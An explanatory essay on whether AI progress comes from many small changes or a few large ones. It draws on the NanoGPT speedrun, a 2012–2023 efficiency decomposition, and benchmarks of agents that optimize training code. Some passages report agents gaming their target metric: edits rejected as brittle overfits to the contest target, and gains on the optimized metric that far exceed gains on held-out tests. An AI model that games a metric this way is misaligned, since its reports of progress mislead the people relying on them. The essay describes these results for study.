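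The gains got much smaller, though. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the time was down to 3 minutes by January 2025. Roughly twenty records had been set by then, each cutting the time by an average of 14 to 15 percent. Later records cut it by an average of about 1.3 percent. The record hardly moved for half of 2025, then fell by about 20 percent in three months, partly through techniques that nobody had published elsewhere. By the following March it was less than half the January 2025 time.

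The early records came mainly from changes to the model's architecture. In the middle phases, contestants turned to attention and parallelization (dividing the work among the chips). More of the later gains came from optimizers and kernels.

METR's author, with help from an AI coding agent, also graded each record by how non-obvious its idea was. A shallow change could be a new setting or a library upgrade. For example, one contributor gained 9 percent by moving to a newer version of PyTorch, the standard machine-learning toolkit. Moderate changes took expertise to adapt, and deep changes were novel. Breakthroughs were research contributions that others adopted widely, such as Muon, an optimizer that first appeared in the third record. Developers of larger models later used Muon, although success in the contest doesn't guarantee that a trick will work at frontier scale.

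Shallow and moderate changes together produced a speed-up of about 21 times, out of a total of 31 times. Because speed-ups multiply, deeper changes contributed a factor of only about 1.5. Nearly 90 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale therefore came from fairly ordinary ideas, which seems to strongly support the incremental view.

But METR also sorted the records by where the ideas came from, and this makes the win less clear. Ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted 3.0, and ideas they invented 1.6. Muon was the only invention in the first twenty records. Much of the early speed-up came from updating an old-fashioned model with what the field already knew. One record gained 30 percent by switching to FlexAttention, a new library for writing attention code efficiently. The switch was shallow work, but it relied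 on a library that took deeper work to build. And since the contest began with a transformer, it can't measure how much the transformer itself contributed.

A third of the later records were inventions, including a new attention mechanism in record 58. So as the easy ideas ran out, contestants needed ideas that were as original as before, if not more so, to make smaller gains.

Four of the records, from late 2025 and early 2026, credit an AI agent along with a human. All four agents were systems built specifically for research, not general coding assistants.

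| Agent | Developer | What the record changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | Hiverge AI | Distributed training, and the gating of connections that skip layers |
| Locus | Intology | Merged several steps of the loss calculation into one kernel |
| Aster | Aster Lab | How kernels read and write memory |
| Station | Dualverse AI | A higher minimum learning rate, and shorter text sequences early in training |

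Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the program's settings, a bug that human contestants had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions shallow to moderate, and none of the ideas originated in the contest. It would be easy to conclude that agents can only make small improvements, but METR points out that recent human records look much the same. Four cases are too few to tell the two apart. Nobody outside the teams knows how closely people directed the agents, how many attempts failed or how much compute the agents used. (*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tests agents more systematically, by asking them to reproduce 19 of the steps between records.)

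In July, METR (2026) estimated that improving the record by another 1 percent costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. At that price, a 1 percent saving pays for itself once someone spends more than $250,000 on the training it speeds up. Frontier labs spend far more than that on a single run. If similar savings were available there at anything like this price, it would make sense for the labs to employ many people to find them, even if most of a lab's existing efficiency came from a rare large idea.

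### A decomposition of progress from 2012 to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues, most of whom work at MIT, studied a longer period that includes the arrival of the transformer. They began with an earlier estimate that training a language model to a given level of performance took 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than it would have with 2012 methods. They wanted to know which changes produced this gain.

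The team measured each change by its compute-equivalent gain. A new method that reaches the same loss as an old one with a fifth of the compute has a gain of 5. The team trained small transformers, changing one component at a time, and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions (the simple formulas applied inside each layer), position encodings, normalization, learning-rate schedules and optimizers. Most individual gains were below 2, and learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

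These small experiments could account for less than a factor of ten. Adding other papers' estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into pieces) raised the total to only about 76, far below 22,000.

The team then looked at whether the gains change with scale. They trained LSTMs, early-style transformers and modern transformers at a range of sizes. For each design, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks as compute C grows, roughly according to a power law:

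removable loss = a × C^(−α)

If two designs have the same exponent α, the better one keeps a constant advantage. If the exponents differ, the advantage grows with every increase in compute. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the old design has an exponent of 0.06 and the new one 0.08. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the compute each design needs gives

gain = k × C^(1 − 0.06/0.08) = k × C^0.25

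where k is a constant. With ten thousand times more compute, the new design's advantage is ten times as large.

Early and modern transformers had almost the same scaling exponent, so the efficiency gain from later refinements was roughly constant across scales. The LSTM's exponent was clearly worse, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at an easy loss target and 29 times at a harder one, and extending the curves to 2017 training budgets gave about 77 times. The team derived the value of the Chinchilla correction mathematically, and it also grows with scale. Their breakdown for 2023 budgets follows, with shares on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply.

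| Change | Gain | Share of the explained gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72 percent |
| Kaplan scaling to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times | 16 percent |
| Everything else in the accounting, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 times | 12 percent |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100 percent |

Two changes therefore explain 88 percent of the gain that the study accounts for. The share of ordinary ideas in the speedrun was about the same. These results are compatible because the speedrun kept the basic design and hardware fixed, while a new design appeared and compute grew enormously between 2012 and 2023.

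### How much can the decomposition bear?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that researchers have shown "conclusively" that past algorithmic progress favoured large scales, which seems too strong. Epoch AI's newsletter points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so figures for the budgets of 2023, at around 10²², require extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in the slope produces a large error in the estimate. However, when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25 percent in either direction, the two changes still accounted for most of the explained gain, so the general result may well be right even if the figure of 352 is wrong.

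Another complaint is that the study tested too few techniques. A commenter on Byrnes's post listed many from recent Chinese models that the experiments left out, and claimed that the field had produced more than forty. One of the paper's authors replied that the study covers only the period up to the first half of 2023, before many of these techniques existed. The study's total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which limits how much omissions from that period could matter. If small, untested innovations made up the whole shortfall, small changes would account for about 28 percent of the gain and the two large ones for 72 percent.

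The evidence that progress comes from many small changes is much better for the period after 2019. METR cites two analyses of the computation needed to match GPT-2. In both, the number of operations fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or roughly 30 over seven years. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of this gain came from the switch to transformers. Byrnes estimates that learning-algorithm improvements since 2018, excluding the transformer and Chinchilla, have given the field less than a factor of ten. He first estimated a factor of three to five, but raised it after readers objected.

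He checked his view against nanochat, a small open-source project whose model matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it takes about $73 of computing, while GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train. He suggests that the 600-fold saving could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimizing the code for the hardware, and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses he chose to be consistent with his argument, not measurements. If they are roughly right, better software and data cut the cost a hundredfold at small scale without a new basic architecture, and data contributed the most.

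The Gundlach study ran no experiments on data, which is probably its biggest omission. Epoch AI's newsletter also points to data, comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, the newsletter author's best guess for recent progress, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain that. The newsletter suggests that better data accounts for much of the improvement. Labs now filter their data heavily, generate some of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars a year on it. Most of that sounds incremental, though training on a stronger model's output is arguably a large change.

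Outsiders also can't test methods that a company keeps to itself. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides progress into scaling, progress shared across the industry, and factors specific to one firm. Shared and firm-specific progress contributed about equally to reducing the size of the smallest model that could reach a given test score. If that holds more widely, a study of published techniques leaves out a good deal of progress, and nobody outside the labs can tell whether that progress came from a few large changes or many small ones.

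Counting operations leaves out changes that make the same operations run faster, as much kernel work does, but these changes played a fairly minor part in the speedrun records. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used AI agents to estimate the operations behind each record and found that savings in operations closely tracked savings in time.

### One idea or many edits?

Part of the disagreement is about what to count as a change. Chinchilla kept the model's design and recommended a different ratio of data to parameters, which might mean editing two numbers in a training script. That makes it incremental by the definition used so far, yet it is one of the two "large" changes in the decomposition. The hard part was getting the evidence, since finding the error in the earlier ratio took many expensive training runs.

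Sources disagree about how large an advance mixture-of-experts was. Clark treats it as a paradigm shift, while Gundlach and colleagues put it among the minor gains, with a factor of 2 that doesn't depend on scale. Forethought cites two papers that found factors of 7 and 20 at large scales. Some of the difference may come from what each group means by the name. DeepSeek-V3's version has 256 specialist parts, eight of which work on any piece of text, along with another part that is always on and a new method of keeping the load even. People who agree on every experimental result might still count this as either one idea or one idea and a dozen refinements. Epoch AI judges in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the innovations that helped DeepSeek-V3 most work best at scale, but that doesn't establish how many innovations there were.

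Small adjustments can also determine how much a large change appears to help. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers long considered a simple optimizer called SGD inferior for training transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap. A new architecture with bad settings could perform worse than an old one that people have tuned for years, and its inventor might give up on it.

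The problem of assigning credit is most serious for scaling. The transformer's estimated advantage rose more than fourfold, from about 77 times at 2017 budgets to 352 times at 2023 budgets. This required no new idea, but it did require much larger training runs, and someone had to make those runs work. Clark describes this cycle of scaling a system up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Byrnes observes that keeping chips busy takes constant effort as they get faster and clusters get bigger. The commenter's figures support this. Large training runs used 30 percent of their chips' theoretical capacity in one 2019 system and 39 percent in a 2025 one, with a peak of 55 percent in between. Years of skilled engineering produced only a small gain in measured efficiency, but without that work much of the new hardware would have sat idle, and labs could not have used the transformer's growing advantage.

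Small changes account for between 12 and 28 percent of the measured algorithmic progress in pretraining from 2012 to 2023, depending on what produced the unexplained part, so they do not appear to add up to most of it. But while the basic design stays the same, ordinary changes can supply most of the improvement, as they did in the speedrun. A lab that wants to scale up also needs many fixes that never show up as gains in efficiency.

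The claim that progress comes from a few large changes still holds over long periods and growing budgets, but it doesn't show that small changes matter little now. The decomposition ends in 2023 and leaves out most of the data work and all of the reinforcement learning that have since become important. It also doesn't predict when the next large change will come. If none arrives for several years, labs will depend on data, scale and small refinements, and the speedrun suggests that refinements alone can keep producing progressively smaller gains for a long time.

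## How well do agents do when asked to improve supplied code?

If refinements can keep improving a model for years, it matters how well agents find them. Published results range from "superhuman" to worse than leaving the code alone. Some of this range reflects differences between the agents' underlying models, but much of it comes from the starting code and the standard that testers compare the results to.

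### RE-Bench in 2024 and 2026

In the original RE-Bench results from 2024, agents beat human experts when both had two hours per environment, but the experts beat the agents when both had more time. This is probably because an agent can try a dozen standard speed-ups while an expert is still reading the code, but the agent runs out of useful ideas sooner. In July 2026, METR still described agents as better than people on small time budgets and worse on large ones.

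METR's published logs of RE-Bench runs record only whether each run passed, presumably based on passing scores that Kwa and colleagues set from experts' day-long runs. Experts used to outperform agents when both had that long, so the 2024 agents look much weaker in the logs than in the two-hour comparison. In Stanford AIMS Lab's table, the later of two Claude 3.5 Sonnet versions passed 9 percent of the time and OpenAI's o1-preview 1 percent.

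The pass rate was 19 percent for o3, released in April 2025, 38 percent for GPT-5 in August and 62 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97.4 percent in February 2026, but GPT-5.3-Codex, released the same month, passed only 25 percent of the time. These samples are small. Claude Opus 4.6's rate is consistent with 38 passes in 39 runs, and GPT-5's with 13 in 34. With so few runs, chance could easily explain the gap between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5, but not the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

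Opus 4.5 may often have scored just below the passing threshold, which a pass rate can't show. METR lists this loss of information as a weakness of pass-or-fail scoring, along with the lack of fully specified limits on an agent's model usage, chips and calls to the scoring function. Opus 4.6's 97 percent pass rate shows that it reliably matches an average expert's day of work on these seven problems. The rate can't show how Opus 4.6 would compare with an expert who had a month, and it leaves later models almost no room to score higher.

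### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic runs the same test whenever it releases a model. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to cut its running time as far as it can, and the faster version must still pass the original correctness checks. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up.

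A 52-fold speed-up is nearly equal to three successive fourfold ones (4 × 4 × 4 = 64). A person would probably need much longer for the second fourfold gain than for the first, and might never manage the third, so the result can't be equated with three days of human work. Anthropic calls Claude superhuman at this part of the research workflow, which seems fair for speed. But the human figure covers only the first day, so it is weak evidence of how far a good engineer would eventually get.

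In a footnote, Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement, and that nobody should read it as a real-world training speed-up. The starting code must have left a lot of room, since contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun took almost two years to make training 33 times faster, by METR's latest count. No lab would spend much money running a script that someone could make 52 times faster. As Anthropic says, it is more useful to compare models on the same script, and by that measure the speed-up grew enormously in a year, from 3 times to 52 times.

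*Autoresearch*, a small open-source program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, provides some evidence of how agents do when code has little room left for improvement. It gives an agent one file of code that trains a small language model. The agent edits the file, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the loss has gone down. *AutoScientists* (2026) compared this single agent with a team of agents. Starting from code with a loss of 0.998 (in bits per byte of text), the single agent took 65 experiments to reach about 0.978, and the team took 34. Both then started again from a version that the team had already tuned to 0.9777. This time the single agent, which also had a list of directions that had already failed, ran 100 experiments without finding an improvement. Its best attempt scored 0.9783, slightly worse than the code it was given.

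### Reproducing the speedrun's records

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, by researchers at Meta and the University of Edinburgh, dates from June 2025. In each of its 19 tasks, an agent receives the script behind one speedrun record and tries to match the next. It may get no help, or it may get a description of what the next record-holder changed, as pseudocode (an outline in near-code), plain text or a short mock paper. The score is the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

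fraction recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record)

If people cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reaches 9.5, it has recovered a quarter.

The test covered four models of the time (DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), each with several ways of organizing its search. Without hints, every combination of model and search method recovered less than 20 percent of the human speed-up on average. Hints helped, but agents often failed to make known improvements work even with detailed descriptions, and later records tended to be harder for them. The results with hints are in some ways more informative, because they show that the agents had trouble implementing ideas they had been given.

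Those models are now well out of date, and the test would be difficult to repeat with current ones because a high score without hints could just mean that their training data included the answers. When METR started newer agents from record 12, set in November 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named techniques from later records. METR didn't use those runs as evidence. Knowing published tricks is part of an engineer's skill and may well account for some of Claude's speed-up on Anthropic's task, but it is less useful at a lab that has already applied them all.

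### Beating a repository's own algorithm

*AI4AI-Bench*, from August 2026, makes a stricter comparison. For each of ten repositories, it runs the original code and the agent's edited version on the same hardware, with the same time limit of up to twelve hours and the same hidden evaluator. The repositories cover ten families of methods, including supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples), reinforcement learning and pruning (removing some of a model's parameters). The benchmark has no human expert for comparison, so the results can't show whether a person would have done better in four hours.

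The testers convert each result to a scale on which 0 is a model that has learned nothing, 0.1 is the repository's own algorithm and 1 is a perfect result. Above 0.1, the score depends on how much of the remaining distance the agent has closed. The pruning task uses perplexity, a measure of prediction error whose logarithm is the loss. The original code leaves a perplexity of 53.4, with a logarithm of 3.98, and the best submissions brought it down to about 13.0, with a logarithm of 2.56. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, with a logarithm of 0, so the score is

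0.1 + 0.9 × (3.98 − 2.56) / 3.98 ≈ 0.42

The study tested 29 configurations of six systems, where a system is a model and the program that runs it. The mean score was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, averaged 0.250. Of the 290 attempts, 124 (43 percent) scored below 0.1, the score for leaving the repository unchanged. In 19 of those 124, the agent's code produced no usable model. Many of the others fell short of 0.1 by so little that rerunning identical code might have made the same difference.

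The averages are low partly because of how the scale works. No model can predict real text perfectly, so a score of 1 on the pruning task is impossible, and 0.42 may be a very good result. The differences between tasks are more informative. Agents did best where the original method left out an obvious step. On pruning, 27 of the 29 configurations beat the original code, compared with only five on distillation (training one model to imitate another) and two on supervised fine-tuning.

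### METR's expenditure horizon

Agents improve programs more than people do on small budgets, but less on large ones. METR's explanation is that agents may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement. If so, the first run finds most of them and later runs find little. An agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget would then gain much less than ten times as much from ten runs.

METR's expenditure horizon, proposed in July 2026, is the budget at which a person's improvement catches up with an agent's. Suppose people deliver a 1 percent speed-up for every $2,500, while an agent finds 1 percent with its first $1,000, another 0.2 percent by the time it has spent $3,000, and nothing after that. At $1,000 the agent is well ahead, because a person would have achieved only 0.4 percent. At $3,000 both have reached 1.2 percent, so the agent's horizon is $3,000. With a larger budget, hiring the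 person achieves more.

METR tried this on the speedrun, whose code people have already optimized heavily. It first estimated the cost of human progress. Two prolific contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8 percent faster. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, then raised those estimates by 58 percent to match the contributors' recollections. Both methods gave about 14 to 16 hours of work per 1 percent speedup. At $150 an hour, 16 hours costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

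METR then started six models from record 78, which takes about 86 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 on model usage and chips over five days. The agents could score their work as often as they liked. Because timings vary from run to run, an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will sometimes keep one that was fast only by chance, so METR re-ran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent, for a horizon of $2,300. METR considers these gains equal to one or two human contributions. It estimates that people have put about $250,000 of labour into the speedrun altogether.

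The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human labour. If a 1 percent gain costs $1,000 of human labour, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The estimate of human cost is probably too low, because it leaves out work such as the roughly 500 hours one contributor spent thinking and chatting about ideas over the year. METR also counted spending on chips for the agents but not for the people, who spent little on them. Chips made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agent runs, so a setup that spent less on chips would help the agents, though METR doubts that it would raise their maximum speed-up much. The starting code already contained contributions from agents, which may have taken some of the easier gains.

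The size of the improvement doesn't depend on any estimate of human wages. Given $10,000 and 32 high-end chips, the best agent made heavily optimized code about 1.5 percent faster. A person working with an agent might do considerably better than either alone, but METR's experiment didn't test that.

### What did the agents change?

METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review what Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had done. The largest edits are below, with gains from the agents' own test runs. These gains add up to more than the re-validated totals.

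| Model | Edit | Gain | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Shorter training schedule, with a larger share for the final stage on long texts | 0.6–0.8% | Accept, good optimization |
| Opus 4.8 | Attention over shorter stretches of text in that stage | About 0.6% | Accept, but less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Training past the end of the schedule until the loss reaches the target | 0.55% | Reject as brittle |
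| GPT-5.5 | Averaging recent versions of the output layer for the final check | 0.5% | Accept, good optimization |
| GPT-5.5 | Freezing part of the model once the loss is almost at the target | 0.5% | Reject as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Rewriting how the program loads its data | 0.4% | Accept, good optimization |

The maintainer liked the data-loading rewrite best. GPT-5.5 had found the slow spot by timing each step, much as a human performance engineer would. But he described the agents' changes overall as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, largely by varying three settings. About 70 percent of the ideas were good enough to accept. METR estimates that these ideas accounted for a smaller share of the speed-up, at 60 percent for Opus 4.8 and 50 percent for GPT-5.5. Some edits were rejected as brittle because they were fitted too closely to this contest's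 exact target, but the maintainer considered some of the underlying techniques quite reasonable, such as freezing parts of the model late in training.

*AI4AI-Bench* has a larger sample of 263 submissions, which a separate language model classified by whether they changed how the run went or how the model learned. Changes to the run include adjusting the training time, the learning rate or the choice of which saved version to keep. Changes to how the model learned include replacing the loss, the update rule, the training data or the source of correct answers. The 122 submissions that changed how the model learned scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the 141 that did not. Stronger systems made such changes more often, so some of the difference is due to better agents getting better scores. Between the lowest and highest reasoning effort settings, the share of submissions that changed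 how the model learned rose from 8 to 64 percent, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

Some of the most successful submissions replaced the repository's method with a known one. The reinforcement-learning task uses a puzzle whose best moves a program can compute. The agents with perfect scores dropped reinforcement learning, generated many puzzles, labelled every step with the best move and trained the model to copy those moves. This was clever, and a good engineer might do the same, but it works only where someone can compute the right answers. On the pruning task, one agent added two rounds of training to a method that originally had none. On a task to find the best way to average 72 models, an agent did prototype engineering even though it was given starter code. It first built a test program that scored a candidate in 0.38 seconds instead of about 190.

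*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) also gave agents existing research repositories, and found that agents that explored a broader range of ideas did better. A May 2026 study, also called *FML-bench*, classified the agents' edits and seems to contradict *AI4AI-Bench*. Every agent it tested mostly proposed changes to the learning recipe, with smaller shares for architecture, data and configuration. Much of the conflict arises because the two studies categorize changes differently. The May study counts optimizers and schedules as part of the learning recipe, while *AI4AI-Bench* treats the learning rate and training length as settings of the run. The May study also counts what agents proposed, whereas *AI4AI-Bench* counts what they submitted after four hours of testing. Agents may propose many changes to the algorithm and then submit the tuning changes because those worked.

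Some support for this comes from a different field. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) labelled edits to programs for mathematical and algorithmic problems, and found that hyperparameter tuning and efficiency changes were over-represented among the edits that improved the programs. (A hyperparameter is a number the training algorithm takes as given, such as the learning rate.) But about half of all the edits carried exactly two labels, so it is often unclear whether an edit counts as tuning. One of these edits, for example, removed the whole final phase of a program and also adjusted several numbers. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) argues the opposite, listing edits that go well beyond changing numbers. The list includes ideas that failed, so it is better evidence of what agents try than of what succeeds.

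If much of the gain comes from tuning, an ordinary tuning program should do about as well as an agent. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this on *autoresearch* in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*. Classical tuners choose values for a fixed list of settings, using statistics from earlier trials, and can't rewrite the code. The team gave them 14 settings and 24 hours on one GPU. The best classical tuner, a 2011 method called TPE, brought the loss from about 0.991 to 0.9768. Claude Opus 4.6, which could rewrite anything in the training file, reached 0.9770. That gap is far smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the two effectively tied, and on this script, at least, the freedom to rewrite the code gave Opus 4.6 no advantage over careful tuning. The best result overall, 0.9739, came from combining Opus 4.6 with another classical tuner.

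Agents also tend to become repetitive. In *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents edited training pipelines and prompt programs for 500 rounds. They kept changing different lines of code, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50 to 70 percent. By round 300, the gains on the metric the agents were optimizing were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on separate tests. Some of that gap is expected, because the separate tests used different material, and training a model on school mathematics helps less with harder problems. But a method that pushed agents towards neglected kinds of change, and undid their work when the gap grew too large, closed much of it. An agent working for weeks on one metric may therefore report steady progress while the model barely improves in other respects.

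The agents' successful edits are mostly tuning and known techniques, with some solid performance engineering. None looks like a new method that other researchers would adopt, as they adopted Muon. Most human contributions to the speedrun don't meet that high standard either.

### Starting without code

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks. In each, the agent gets a problem, a dataset and a metric, but no baseline code, and has to write a program that trains a model. Agents beat the best published human result on four tasks and fell short of it on sixteen.

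The tests differ in too many ways to show that agents are good at improving code and bad at starting from nothing. *AIRS-Bench* compares agents with the best published result in a field, which is usually much harder to beat than the average expert's day of work used in RE-Bench. *AIRS-Bench* also used models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, and GPT-4o didn't pass any RE-Bench runs either. Measuring how much the starter code helps would require giving the same current model the same problem with and without it.

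## How do these tasks differ from incremental work inside a lab?

Even if the highest estimates are right and most lab work is incremental, an agent that excels at starter-code optimization tasks might be of limited use there, because lab staff make their small improvements under different conditions. When Wijk and colleagues released RE-Bench, they acknowledged that its environments are smaller in scope than real research engineering and have clearer objectives and shorter feedback loops. The smaller scope means that, in a test, a gain only has to work on one model and doesn't have to fit with anyone else's changes, and the agent needs no knowledge of code beyond the files it receives.

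### Choosing the metric and waiting for the result

A test comes with a metric, but staff at a lab have to choose their own. They want a more useful model, and because nobody can measure usefulness directly, they rely on proxies such as the loss, a score on coding problems or the cost of an answer. These proxies can conflict, since a cheaper answer is often a worse one.

Whoever chooses the metric also makes some of the research decisions. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave agents one small training program and nine targets, including the number of parameters, the memory used in training and the delay in answering a request. Agents trying to shrink the model found that it could reuse a single block of parameters at all eight of its layers, which is a change of architecture. Targets for training and serving efficiency led agents towards memory and systems work instead.

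Slow feedback probably hurts an agent that relies on volume more than it hurts a person who tries a few well-chosen changes. Wijk and colleagues found that most agent solutions scored close to zero, but agents submitted new ones more than ten times as fast as the human experts and occasionally found a very good one. This strategy is sensible when a failed attempt takes a few minutes. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy's *autoresearch* agent ran 700 experiments in two days. If each result took a day, 700 experiments in a row would take almost two years. A lab could run many of them at once, but it would need chips for each, and the agent couldn't use one result to design the next.

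### Testing a change at increasing sizes

Quick feedback usually requires small models, but the lab wants to improve a large one. Labs therefore use the stepwise testing that Sholto Douglas described. In outline, a researcher trains two small models, identical except for the new change, and compares how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. She repeats the comparison on larger models and plots the gain against compute. If the curve suggests that the gain will hold at larger scales, the lab can add the change to a bigger run with other changes that have passed, and eventually to the main run.

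Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with ten times the parameters also needs ten times the data, so training it takes about a hundred times the compute. A lab can therefore run thousands of tests at the smallest size but only a handful near full size.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher adds a lookup table with an entry for every common pair of neighbouring words. A small model has too few parameters to learn all these pairs well, so the table helps it a lot, while a large model learns most of them anyway. At 100 million parameters the table saves 16 percent of the training compute, and the saving halves with each tenfold increase in model size. Reading the table adds 3 percent to the compute at every size.

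| Parameters | Saving from the table | Cost of reading it | Net effect | One training run on the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 16% | 3% | 13% better | 10 minutes |
| 1 billion | 8% | 3% | 5% better | 17 hours |
| 10 billion | 4% | 3% | 1% better | 10 weeks |
| 100 billion | 2% | 3% | 1% worse | 19 years |

A starter-code test at the smallest size would record a 13 percent gain, and for that model it would be correct. In the lab, the change improves the result at each of the three sizes the researcher can afford to test. Only the trend argues against it. An agent doing her job would have to ask for the larger runs, notice that the gain was shrinking, and recommend dropping an idea that had raised its score every time. (Labs use far more chips for larger runs, so nobody waits 19 years, but somebody pays for the chips.)

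Real changes do fade like this, although researchers disagree about how often. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the standard optimizer, with ten alternatives, each carefully tuned. The best were about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Many papers had claimed a factor of 2, often against a badly tuned baseline. Correcting just the learning rate in one widely copied recipe doubled the training speed of a 100-million-parameter model.

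*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a more favorable result for the same family of optimizers, which includes Muon. The gain stayed near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as long as the researchers used the right rule to rescale settings such as the learning rate as the model grew. With the wrong rule, the gain quickly vanished. The two studies also used different amounts of data per parameter, so tuning may not explain the whole disagreement. But a gain that fades may reflect a weakness in the idea or a failure to readjust its settings, and researchers at the lab have to find out which before they abandon the idea. Both studies tested only models below 1.5 billion parameters, which are far smaller than a frontier model.

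A longer run on a model of the same size can expose the same problem. The agents in *Auto-Research Arena* tested each program with ten minutes of training. Chen and colleagues retrained six of the winning programs for an hour, alongside the original program the agents had started from, and all six ended with a higher loss than the original. One winner reached a loss of 0.9593 bits per byte after 30 minutes, using 43 percent fewer tokens than the original needed to reach that loss, and it stayed ahead until about minute 51. By the end of the hour, its loss was 0.9478 and the original's was 0.9295.

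The main cause seems to be the learning-rate schedule. The agents' programs had cut their learning rates to almost nothing before the half-hour mark, so they could learn little afterwards. An engineer would fix this by stretching the schedule, so the result doesn't show that the ideas were bad. But the programs' mid-run lead may overstate how good they were. The original improved steeply in its last twelve minutes, which suggests that its learning rate was still coming down. Wen and colleagues warn that the ranking of optimizers can change late in training for this reason.

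The underlying ideas did better than the finished programs. Chen and colleagues collected the agents' discoveries in a library and let an agent select, combine and modify them in a new search with hour-long runs. The resulting model reached 0.9112, compared with 0.9295 for the original model of the same size. Some of that improvement may come from the extra search rather than the library, but the result suggests small tests can produce useful candidates when someone adapts them afterwards.

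An agent may not recognize when its findings need adapting to a new setting. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that improved an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters and ten image categories, then moved to one with 22 million parameters and a hundred categories. Mixup, which trains the model on blends of two pictures, lowered accuracy by 0.68 percentage points in the small setting and raised it by 0.77 in the larger one. The agent carried its old settings over without comment and rechecked them only when a person prompted it. The task became harder as the model grew, so size may not be what reversed the result. A simple remedy is to label each finding with the conditions in which it held. Other automated systems also don't check whether their findings transfer. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), for example, acknowledges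 that its procedure doesn't test whether the best small-scale ideas work at larger scale.

Small tests can also lead researchers to reject good ideas. An architecture whose advantage grows with compute, as the transformer's did, may look mediocre in a ten-minute run. Douglas gave this as one reason for labs to keep training big models even though the same chips could run many more small experiments. A team that improves only small models may end up with methods that don't work at scale.

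### Do speedrun gains matter to frontier labs?

The NanoGPT speedrun is also disputed because of its scale. METR (2026) cautions that training the speedrun's 124-million-parameter model probably looks very different from what matters for models above 100 billion parameters, which often have different architectures. Gundlach notes that the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, expects some of the innovations not to scale. Some, such as a particular adjustment to the learning rate, may work at only one model size.

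Some other improvements depend on the contest's hardware. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the program ran measurably slower with 56 or 72 of a certain kind of parameter than with 64. The contributor who wrote it guessed that 64 divides into convenient groups across the contest's eight GPUs. The discovery helped in the contest, but it is hard to imagine a lab using it. He had worked on language models for only six months, in his free time, and called most of his own improvements "pretty surface level". He assumed the labs were well ahead. A commenter compared the contest to hobbyists finding better ways to grow a common bacterium, which is useful practice but unlikely to help a well-funded company.

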